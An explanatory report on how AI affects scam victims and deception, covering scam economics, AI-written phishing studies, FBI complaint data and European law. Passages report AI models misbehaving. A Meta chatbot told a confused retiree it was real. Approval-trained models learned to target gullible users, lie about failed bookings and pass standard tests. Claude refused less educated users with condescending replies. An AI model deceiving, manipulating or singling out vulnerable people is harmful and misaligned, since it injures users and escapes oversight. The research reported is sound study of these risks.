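In an advance-fee scam, someone promises the victim a large sum and asks for a payment to release it. The best-known version is an email with a story about stolen millions and corrupt officials that most people find laughable. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) looked at such emails collected on a website and found that 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, so a scammer who is already lying could easily pick a less suspicious place.

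Herley argues that scammers want most people to ignore the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence that someone has to keep up. A more believable email would attract many people who realise it is a scam only after the scammer has spent time on them. An absurd one puts them off at the start, because experienced internet users have seen it before and others look it up or ask a sensible relative. Those who still reply are the scammer's best prospects. Herley expects that a more believable email would bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but less profit.

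In effect, the email sorts people partly by their digital literacy. Experienced users are less likely to pay, and scammers don't spend time trying to persuade them. But scammers will leave them alone only as long as conversations take a lot of their time.

Herley puts this as a formula. If a failed conversation costs the scammer C and a successful one brings a net gain of G, talking to everyone is profitable only when

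**share of people who would pay > C ÷ (G + C)**

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who targets everyone profits only if a success earns more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective, which is hard when potential victims are rare. In one of Herley's examples, one person in ten would pay, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who is likely to pay. The most profitable strategy is to pursue about a quarter of the population, which reaches 82% of the potential victims. If only one person in 100 would pay and nothing else changes, the most profitable strategy reaches 34% of them. The others escape because finding them would mean pursuing too many people who won't pay. In extreme cases, Herley calculates, a tenfold fall in the share of potential victims can cut the number of actual victims a thousandfold.

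This model shows what would be profitable but isn't evidence of what scammers think, and some may just copy an email that worked for someone else. But there is good evidence that today's scammers screen people to save labour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. The workers befriend or court a victim for weeks before proposing a fake investment. They ask early on about a person's job, family and investment experience, then drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

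This screening serves the same purpose as the absurd email, but it selects for more than gullibility. Workers look for people who are lonely and have savings, so a lonely engineer with a good pension may suit them better than a poor, gullible villager.

### What happens when conversations get cheap

Lower costs could change who loses money to scams. Suppose a scammer could hold a long exchange with any of a million people. A tenth of them are credulous, and each has a 5% chance of paying by the end. The rest are wary, and each has a 0.5% chance. Every victim pays $2,000.

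| | Credulous group | Wary group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Chance of paying | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average takings per conversation | $100 | $10 |
| Profit per conversation if it costs $50 | $50 | –$40 |
| Profit per conversation if it costs $0.50 | $99.50 | $9.50 |
| Victims if a conversation costs $50 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Victims if a conversation costs $0.50 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

At $50 per conversation, only the credulous group is worth pursuing. Talking to all one million people would bring in $19 million but cost $50 million, so the scammer needs something like the absurd email to keep wary people from replying. At $0.50 per conversation, both groups are profitable. The number of victims rises from 5,000 to 9,500, and the scammer's profit rises from $5 million to $18.5 million. The absurd email now loses the scammer an average of $9.50 in profit for each wary person it puts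 off.

The credulous group's share of the victims falls from 100% to about 53%, but a credulous person still has a 5% chance of losing money, ten times that of a wary person. Looking only at the victims would therefore understate the remaining gap between skilled and unskilled users. The harm has spread to the wary group without falling for the credulous one. In the formula for expected loss, the wary group's contacts have increased because AI has made conversation cheap, while everyone's susceptibility is unchanged.

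The wary group becomes profitable to scam as soon as a conversation costs less than $10, which does not require costs to fall a hundredfold.

### Where the example may fail

The example assumes that the scammer can sort people perfectly, which makes AI look less harmful to the credulous group than it may be. An absurd email probably puts off some credulous people too. If it puts off 60% of them, the scammer starts with only 2,000 victims. Once AI makes conversations inexpensive, the scammer can send a plainer email and reach the rest, raising the number of credulous victims to 5,000. AI would then have increased the losses of the least skilled as well as adding new victims.

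It also assumes a single scammer. If ten gangs each held a conversation with everyone, and the outcomes were independent, about 40% of the credulous group would lose money at least once, compared with 5% of the wary group. The difference in risk would grow from 4.5 percentage points to about 35. In practice, some victims would run out of money or become more careful after the first loss, and gangs might target others again.

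Wary people may also have more to lose. If each wary victim lost $6,000 instead of $2,000, the wary group would still not be worth pursuing at $50 per conversation. At $0.50 per conversation, the group would account for 73% of the money lost but fewer than half of the victims.

The chances of paying could also change. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, notes that these messages contain fewer obvious grammar and spelling errors. This removes a useful clue for people who learned to spot scams by their bad English, but doesn't affect those who never noticed the errors. If this tripled the wary group's chance of paying to 1.5% and left the credulous group's unchanged, 73% of the victims would come from the wary group. Public warnings could instead lower both groups' chances.

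The largest doubt is whether AI has made long conversations cheaper for scammers. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than AI. The gangs pay these workers little and control them with debt and violence, so a conversation may never have cost the gangs close to $50. The gangs' victims may already include many fairly wary people, in which case cheap AI would change less than the example suggests. However, the interviews ended in 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expected AI prices to keep falling and police raids to make large compounds harder to run.

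AI would not remove every other limit on the gangs either. In the compounds, 87% of the staff chat with victims and build trust, but senior specialists take over to get the money. Insiders thought this stage too important to leave to software. Gangs also need accounts to receive the money, and banks may block the payments. If these limits hold, a gang that could use AI to chat with any number of people for free would still have to choose whom to pursue, probably the richest people who seemed ready to pay.

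Cheaper conversations would also weaken one defence against scams. Some people reply to scammers just to waste their time, and Herley suggests that flooding scammers with plausible but useless targets could make some scams unprofitable. In the example, a time-waster costs the scammer $50 if a person writes the scammer's messages and $0.50 if AI does, so it would take a hundred times as many time-wasters to cost the scammer as much.

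### Tests with phishing emails

Phishing usually involves little conversation, so the work goes into the first message, especially in "spear phishing", where the sender tailors it to a particular person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI could do this work. They recruited 101 people, mainly through university flyers and email lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

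| Email | Share who clicked the link | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Generic scam email | 12% | 3 |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 13 |
| Written by AI for each person | 54% | 14 |
| Written by AI, then checked by a person | 56% | 14 |

The jump from 12% to 54% shows that a relevant, well-written email works much better than a generic one. It does not show that AI writes better phishing emails than people do, since the experts did just as well. The experts wrote a single email about research opportunities for their whole group, which suited an audience of students and researchers but would probably do worse with a more varied audience.

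AI's advantage is its low cost. When the researchers did the AI's job by hand for four people, they took an average of 34 minutes per person to look up public information and write the email. The AI did the same work for about four cents.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated how this affects a fraudster's profits. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, a rate borrowed from ordinary online marketing, and that each payoff is worth $136. On these figures, a tailored email that 54% of people click brings in about $1.70. Writing one by hand takes half an hour, worth about $2.70 at the average Russian wage, so the fraudster loses money unless roughly 86% of recipients click. An AI-written email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of the fraudster's time, and makes money if more than about 4% click.

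As in the invented example, people who rarely click become worth writing to. The thresholds are rough, because nobody knows how often a click leads to a theft. The estimate also leaves out the time a fraudster needs to turn a click into money. Building the system would cost about another $16,000 in labour, so under the middle assumptions a fraudster would have to write to about 10,000 people to break even.

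The participants were a fairly skilled group. All had a link to a university, and 28% worked in or studied technology and computer science. More than half of those who got a tailored email still clicked the link, and about 40% of the explanations given in the two AI groups mentioned personal relevance as a reason to trust the email. General digital skill therefore seems to offer limited protection against a message that fits the reader's interests. But clicking a link about a research project is a much smaller mistake than typing in a password or sending money, and a student has good reason to be interested in such an email. Heiding and colleagues did not compare click rates across fields of study, so the experiment cannot show whether computer scientists were more careful than others.

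Tailored phishing could shift some harm towards skilled people, because it relies on what a fraudster can find out about the target. In this experiment, the AI found accurate and useful information on 88% of the people it researched. Students and academics often have public profiles that list their projects and colleagues. A retired farmer who has never been online leaves a fraudster much less to work with, though relatives' posts or stolen customer records may fill the gap.

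In a later experiment on older people, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club, both in California. Each received between one and three AI-written emails, 268 in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link in at least one. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

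The two experiments differ in too many ways for their results, 54% in the first and 11% in the second, to show that older people are much harder to fool than students. The first used AI-written emails tailored to each recipient's work, while the second used general templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. The researchers also used different AI models, recruited people differently and gave them different descriptions of the study.

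The second experiment on its own is also weak evidence about older people. It had no younger group that received the same emails and no emails written by humans, so it cannot show whether age or AI made any difference. Members of a computer club probably have better digital skills than most people their age and may have heard more warnings about phishing. All the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which Heiding and Lermen think made them more cautious than usual. Only 12 people clicked, so chance alone leaves a plausible range of roughly 6% to 18% for the click rate.

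A better test would use practical tasks to measure the digital skills of younger and older people from one population, then send both groups the same mix of AI-written and human-written emails. It would also have to be much larger. If the true rates were 10% and 15%, for example, a study with 100 people in each group would usually miss the difference.

*SoK* cites evidence that people with lower technical literacy and little security training are more vulnerable to AI-written phishing, but that a convincing message from an apparent authority figure can still deceive experienced users. It also reports that people of different ages may trust AI-written messages more, and be more willing to comply with them, when the supposed sender seems credible. This supports the example's assumption that wary people have a lower but not negligible chance of paying. It doesn't show whether less skilled people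 are twice or ten times as likely to pay, and that ratio determines how much of the harm falls on them.

A more recent study suggests why experience may help less than it used to. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails from an archive with emails that AI wrote using people's public social media posts. Participants rated the AI-written emails as more realistic on average (4.17 versus 3.77) and less suspicious. Among the AI-written emails, the more personal ones tended to arouse less suspicion (a correlation of –0.49). Participants were most suspicious of attempts to frighten or flirt with the reader, probably because these tend to come from strangers. The participants knew they were judging emails, and someone clearing an inbox at work is likely to be less careful.

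### A week of messages from a stranger

Test emails show only whether people take the first step. In their second study, Gressel and colleagues came closer to testing the labour Herley had in mind, the long conversation that builds trust. They recruited 32 people from a university community and its networks and told them they would message two partners for a week as part of a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a person and the other was an AI posing as one. Ten people withdrew, leaving 22, most of them graduates.

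On the last day, the AI and the human partner each asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% installed it when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

This result suggests that AI can build trust in a romance scam at least as well as an amateur. However, the difference in installations was only about six people, and the AI suggested a productivity app while the human suggested a puzzle game, so some participants may just have found the AI's suggestion more useful. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas workers in a scam compound have months of practice and face punishment if they miss their targets. The researchers also required participants to chat with both partners for at least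 15 minutes a day, while a real scammer has to keep the victim interested from the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings.

Gressel and colleagues argue that AI that can deceive graduates would probably deceive less skilled people more easily. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Less educated people might chat less, write shorter messages or distrust strangers more. Susceptibility to this kind of scam may also depend more on loneliness than on digital skill, as the gangs' screening suggests.

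Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, but almost all of them accepted its excuses. When told that one of their two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. It may also mean that people can notice the signs but don't look for them until they know AI is a possibility, so basic AI literacy could help. Recognizing an AI would not help people spot a human scammer, though, and suspecting every stranger would make it hard to meet anyone online.

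In all three experiments, the researchers found that the safeguards in commercial chatbots did not reliably prevent this kind of misuse.

Gangs already use AI, mostly to help their workers. In 34 interviews from late 2024 and 2025, every insider described using ChatGPT daily to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. None described an AI running the whole scam. Translation may have the most effect on who becomes a victim. According to the insiders, it lets the gangs write fluently in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Some people once received few scams, or only badly written ones, because few fraudsters spoke their language. They may lose that protection whatever their digital skills, and they may have had less practice in recognising scams than English speakers have.

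### Complaints that mention AI

Complaints give some idea of what AI has done to people outside experiments. 2025 was the first year in which the FBI separately recorded complaints that mention AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). There is no earlier figure to compare them with, so they cannot show whether AI scams are increasing.

| | All complaints, 2025 | Complaints that mention AI |
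|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 |
| Reported losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Over-60s' share of complaints | 20% | 14% |
| Over-60s' share of losses | 37% | 39% |
| Over-60s' average loss per complaint | $38,500 | $112,000 |

People over 60 lost $352 million in the complaints that mention AI. That is 39% of the losses in those complaints, close to their 37% share of all losses, so at first sight AI scams seem to affect the age groups much as other internet crime does.

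The mix of fraud types accounts for the small difference. Investment scams make up 71% of losses in complaints that mention AI, compared with 41% of all losses, and older people bear an unusually large share of investment losses. If their share of losses from each type of fraud were the same in the AI complaints as in the FBI's overall figures, they would account for about 39% of AI-related losses, matching the share they reported. The large number of investment scams probably also helps explain the high average loss. The data therefore show no sign that AI makes a given type of fraud fall more heavily on older people.

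That conclusion depends on how accurately complaints are labelled. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. A victim who never realised that AI wrote the messages would not mention it, so the complaint would not count. But a complaint about a fake "AI trading robot" could count even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI because the scam was so convincing.

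The true total is probably much higher than the $893 million in the FBI's count of AI-related complaints of every kind. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to Southeast Asian gangs that use trafficked workers. Every recent insider from this kind of operation described using AI every day. If AI helped write the messages behind just half of these losses, it was involved in $3.6 billion of them, about four times the FBI's figure. But AI didn't necessarily cause those losses, since a worker who used it to correct a few sentences might have succeeded without it.

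The undercount may also vary by type of fraud. Victims reported losing about $5 million to "distress" scams, which include calls that use a cloned voice of a relative who seems to be in trouble. A victim can discover the cloning by calling the relative afterwards, but someone who spent two months exchanging messages with an invented investor has no similar way to find out who or what wrote them.

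The share of AI scams that victims fail to recognise may also vary by age, which matters more when comparing older and younger victims. AI is mentioned in 1.6% of complaints from people over 60, compared with 2.4% of all other complaints and 2.7% of those from people 17 and under. Older people may encounter fewer scams that use AI, or they may be less likely to recognise it. If they actually encountered AI as often as everyone else, and the missing cases cost as much on average as the ones they reported, their share of AI-related losses would be about half instead of 39%.

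The shares are also uncertain because giving an age is optional. Complaints without one account for about $4 billion of all reported losses, and the 37% figure includes none of that money in older people's losses. Excluding those complaints would raise older people's share to about 46%. The 39% figure has the same problem, but the FBI does not give the age breakdown needed to correct it. If people who mentioned AI were more likely than others to give their age, older people's true share of AI-related losses could be lower than their share of losses in general.

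## Chatbots that mislead or manipulate their own users

Chatbots can also harm people without a criminal controlling them. A company may allow its chatbots to make false claims, or unintentionally reward manipulation when training them. Weak digital skills could make both more dangerous, but the evidence is mixed. One man died on his way to meet a chatbot, and illness seems to have mattered more than digital skills in his case.

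### The chatbot that claimed to be real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who lived in New Jersey, exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", an AI character created by Meta. The Reuters journalist Horwitz (2025) reconstructed what happened from the chat transcripts and the family's account in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Wongbandue's first message was just the letter "T", and Billie's replies soon became flirtatious. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her.

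When he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot replied "I'm REAL". It invited him to visit and gave him a New York address with a door code. On 25 March 2025 his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and the police told the family they could not stop him. He set off for the train that evening, fell near a car park and died three days later.

Wongbandue had not always been easy to mislead. He arrived from Thailand speaking no English, earned a degree in electrical engineering and became a chef. He used Facebook well enough to chat with friends in Thailand late into the night. But he never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, had got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening.

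He may also have known little about AI, but his wife's reaction suggests that this was not decisive. When their daughter looked at the messages and said that Billie was an AI, his wife replied, "It's a what?" Yet she had suspected all along that someone was luring him to New York to rob him. Although she was wrong about who was luring him, that suspicion would have kept her from making the trip herself.

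A warning that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate appeared at the top of the chat, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the character's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Someone with good AI literacy would probably have trusted the "AI" label over the tick.

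Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real people. Horwitz also obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules for its AI products. The rules did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human or proposing to meet users, nor did they require accurate information. After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic conversations with children but kept those that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting dates and claiming to be real.

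The character's Instagram account has since gone offline, according to The Decoder. Meta did more to protect teenagers. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to block AI characters, and in January 2026 the company suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. Neither step would have helped a confused 76-year-old man, because both applied only to teenagers. Since December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts they see, which gives the company another commercial reason to keep them talking. Fortune (2025) reports that the only way to opt out is not to use the AI.

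New York and Maine now require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person. New York requires the notice when a conversation begins and at least every three hours. Wongbandue's whole exchange with Billie was about a thousand words long, so he might never have seen a second notice. One specialist in Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* doubts that a one-line disclaimer would be enough for users who misunderstand what a companion chatbot is. The same specialist thinks most users already know it isn't human and talk to it because it meets a need, in which case a disclaimer would change little for them either.

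### How training can single out susceptible users

Billie's flirting was at least partly a design choice, since Meta's policies treated romantic overtures as a feature. But a chatbot can also learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that training may strengthen an AI system's tendency to influence people if doing so brings it more reward.

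*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is rewarded for its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model answered simulated users, and a second AI model decided whether each user would give the answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until approval stopped rising.

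They used four settings, and at first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in some way.

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | An enjoyable experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
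| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful answers. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

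Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice would please 98% of users, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please them all. The gain is only two percentage points, but it was enough for training to produce this behavior.

Such behaviour is hard to notice. If 2% of users were susceptible and a company checked 100 conversations at random, there would be a 13% chance that none involved a susceptible user, and on average only two would. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not help either, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

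Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. A user could catch the lie by checking for a confirmation email, but might mistake the steering for ordinary advice.

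All the users in the experiment were simulated, and their traits were unusually easy to read, although Williams and colleagues report that the chatbots still targeted susceptible users when the descriptions did not call them gullible. They chose the 2% figure, which is not an estimate of how many real users would reward harmful answers. They trained on conversations of only one or two turns because longer ones made training unstable. They found similar problems in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but even those are small by today's standards.

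At least one product people used has shown a sign of the same pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. This supports the basic mechanism, but the flattery affected users in general, and OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out susceptible people.

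If a widely used chatbot did learn to target users this way, it would affect the gap between skilled and unskilled users differently from AI-written scams. Scammers have a reason to pursue wary people too when AI makes each conversation take little effort, whereas a chatbot trained on user approval could leave wary people alone and mainly harm susceptible ones. Susceptible users would not necessarily have weak digital skills. The cues in the experiment were gullibility and dependence, and a lonely programmer might show both. Some of the learned deceptions would also work on almost anyone, because a user who cannot see whether a booking went through has to rely on the chatbot's report.

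### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

Chatbots can also give some people worse answers than others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short description of an invented or anonymised user before multiple-choice questions. The descriptions varied the user's education, fluency in English and home country. The researchers put 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3, and compared the answers with those the models gave without a description.

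On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the user seemed less educated or was not a native English speaker. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and the evidence for them was strong only for Claude. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and less fluent. Among highly educated users, home country made almost no difference for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

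Claude also refused to answer these users more often.

| Model | Refusals with no description | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Claude answered some of these questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding information it could have given. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, the topics it refused included nuclear power, anatomy and women's health. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and found that about 44% used condescending or mocking language and some imitated broken English.

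Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly to blame. People who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn that less accurate answers please less educated users. The researchers did not test this explanation, which resembles the mechanism in the approval experiment. Prejudice in the text the models learned from could have the same effect.

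The study may exaggerate the problem, because few people introduce themselves before asking a science question and some of the invented descriptions were caricatures. Real users give weaker clues through their spelling and choice of words. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations can build up a description without the user writing one. The three models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how chatbots treat users today. A better test would compare current models' answers to real questions from people whose education and fluency researchers had measured.

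Even a small loss of accuracy could matter if the people who get worse answers are also less likely to notice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who could search the web while using a chatbot, found that those who knew more about chatbots were better at identifying the right answer when the chatbot misled them. Access to a search engine was not enough, because some participants trusted the chatbot by default and rarely checked its answers. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, especially when they faced conflicting information.

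### Does knowing less about AI make people use it more?

What people know about AI may also affect how much they use chatbots. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found across seven studies that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. One study compared 27 countries, and the others measured people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice tests rather than self-ratings.

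In one study, 234 American students took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would use AI to write four assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it at all to handing in its work unchanged. Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower. A student who got ten more answers right would therefore give a rating about half a point lower, which is half the distance between using AI for ideas and using it to write a first draft.

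Tully and colleagues explain this by the sense of magic that AI can create. People who don't know how a program can write a love poem are more likely to feel awe when it does. People who knew less about AI were keener on it, even though they thought it less capable and feared its effects more. The pattern reversed for tasks that did not seem to need human qualities such as emotion. The sense of magic could make companion chatbots like Billie especially attractive to people with low AI literacy.

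Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from aiming AI products at people who know less about AI, and that explaining how AI works may reduce its appeal. A company that followed this advice would recruit users who are worse at spotting its chatbot's mistakes.

The evidence is weaker for chatbots than for AI in general. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study that asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. For image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps, people who scored one standard deviation higher on AI literacy had 32% lower odds of having used a given tool in the past six months. For the fifth kind, writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

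There may still be a link between AI literacy and chatbot use. When Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for the same factors as Tully and colleagues, people with lower AI literacy did use writing assistants significantly more often. But this result depends on the choice of adjustments, which makes it a weak basis for a forecast. Both analyses also rely on people's memory of what they used, and neither can show that low AI literacy causes greater use.

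These findings are compatible with the French statistics, in which AI use was largely confined to people with digital skills, because someone can be good with a computer and know little about AI. Those with the weakest digital skills may rarely open a chatbot, which would protect them for now. The people most exposed to misleading chatbots may be confident internet users who have never learned where AI fails. Their number could grow as companies build chatbots into services that people already use, such as the app where Wongbandue talked to his friends and met Billie.

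### How far AI can change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, on how much chatbots can influence political views when instructed to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models and then rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

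The models shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points when given the most effective instructions. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. A newer trial, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

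Telling the models to pack in facts and evidence was more effective than telling them to use storytelling or appeal to people's moral values. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Conversations averaged nine minutes, so it made nearly three claims a minute, and few people, however skilled, could check them that fast.

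Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A company or campaign that optimised a chatbot for persuasion could therefore make it less truthful without setting out to lie. It would not need an expensive model either, since extra training raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o.

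People could still differ widely around the 10-point average, including by education or knowledge. The one indirect clue is that giving the models personal information, which in some tests included age, gender and political views, added only about 0.4 points. If different groups were open to very different arguments, we might expect this information to help more. But the models may have used it badly, and the same arguments can still persuade some people more than others.

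This seems at odds with the approval experiment, in which the result depended on telling users apart. But Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to want opposite answers. The British participants were real people hearing a case for a political position, and they may have been more alike. Learned targeting is probably more dangerous when a chatbot gives personal advice or companionship than when it argues about taxes, because people differ more in what they want to hear from an adviser or companion.

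The evidence on AI literacy is better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A chatbot argued against each participant's view on housing policy or another political topic. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one-sided information.

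The warning cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%. The reduction was about 1.8 points in the first experiment and just over 3 in the second. Telling people which side the AI would argue for, in addition to warning them, made no clear difference. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in AI in general, which suggests that it made them more careful without putting them off AI. But it may also have made them resist accurate arguments; the experiments measured changes of opinion, not whether people could tell good claims from bad ones.

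This is stronger evidence than a survey comparing people with high and low AI literacy, because randomly chosen participants saw the warning. It shows that one piece of knowledge can make people less susceptible, but not who benefits most, because the main analysis compares topics and persuasive tactics rather than people with more and less education. People who know least about AI have the most to learn from the warning, but they may also be less likely to read or understand it. Attention and bot checks removed about 12% of those recruited, so the results provide little evidence about people who skip text. Billie's warning disappeared from the screen after a few messages, and it did not mention that the character might claim to be real.

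### Does European law protect people with weak digital skills?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system seriously distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or just its effect, so a company cannot avoid the ban merely by showing that it did not intend the result.

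Low digital literacy is not on the list, though a lawyer could try to argue that the listed categories cover it. Many older people have weak digital skills, as do many people with little schooling. A "specific social or economic situation" might cover someone too poor to have had a computer, since the act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. But the legal ground would then be the person's age or poverty, and the lack of skill would be treated as a consequence of it.

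A middle-aged office worker with a decent income and poor digital skills would have a much weaker claim. Weak digital skills are so common in the EU that it would be odd to treat them as a specific social situation. The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices also explicitly protects groups of consumers who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity". The AI Act leaves credulity out, which suggests that being easy to fool is not enough by itself.

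This could make the ban fit some cases poorly. The act did not apply to Wongbandue, who lived in the United States, but a European in his condition could probably point to a disability. It would be harder to show that the chatbot exploited it, since the Reuters reporter got much the same flirting and the same claims to be real. The model trained by Williams and colleagues clearly singled out susceptible people, but their weakness was gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, which Article 5 does not name.

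Another part of Article 5 might fill this gap. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, again if significant harm is likely. The ban protects everyone, whatever their skills. But courts would have to decide whether a technique counts as purposeful when a model learned it in training and nobody at the company knew. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an AI system intends anything, so a court may look instead at what the company knew or should have checked.

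Neither ban is likely to cover the unequal answers that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. Wrong answers to science questions seldom distort anyone's behaviour or do serious harm, even if less educated people get more of them.

The act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Because that standard assumes a fairly capable user, a chatbot could be exempt even though some people with weak digital skills would mistake it for a human.

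## Training people to recognise scams and AI fakes

People can protect themselves from AI-assisted deception by learning to recognise it, or by adopting habits that protect them even when they fail to recognise it. Short lessons help people spot fakes in a quiz, at least for a while. There is much less evidence that lessons stop people from losing money, and some lessons just make people more suspicious of everything. Habits such as calling a relative back look more promising against cloned voices, but hardly anyone has tested them.

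### How well people do without training

A cloned voice is hard to tell from the real one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans using a service that costs as little as $5 a month. In one test, 304 people heard two short clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, but rarely when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. In a second test, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real clips.

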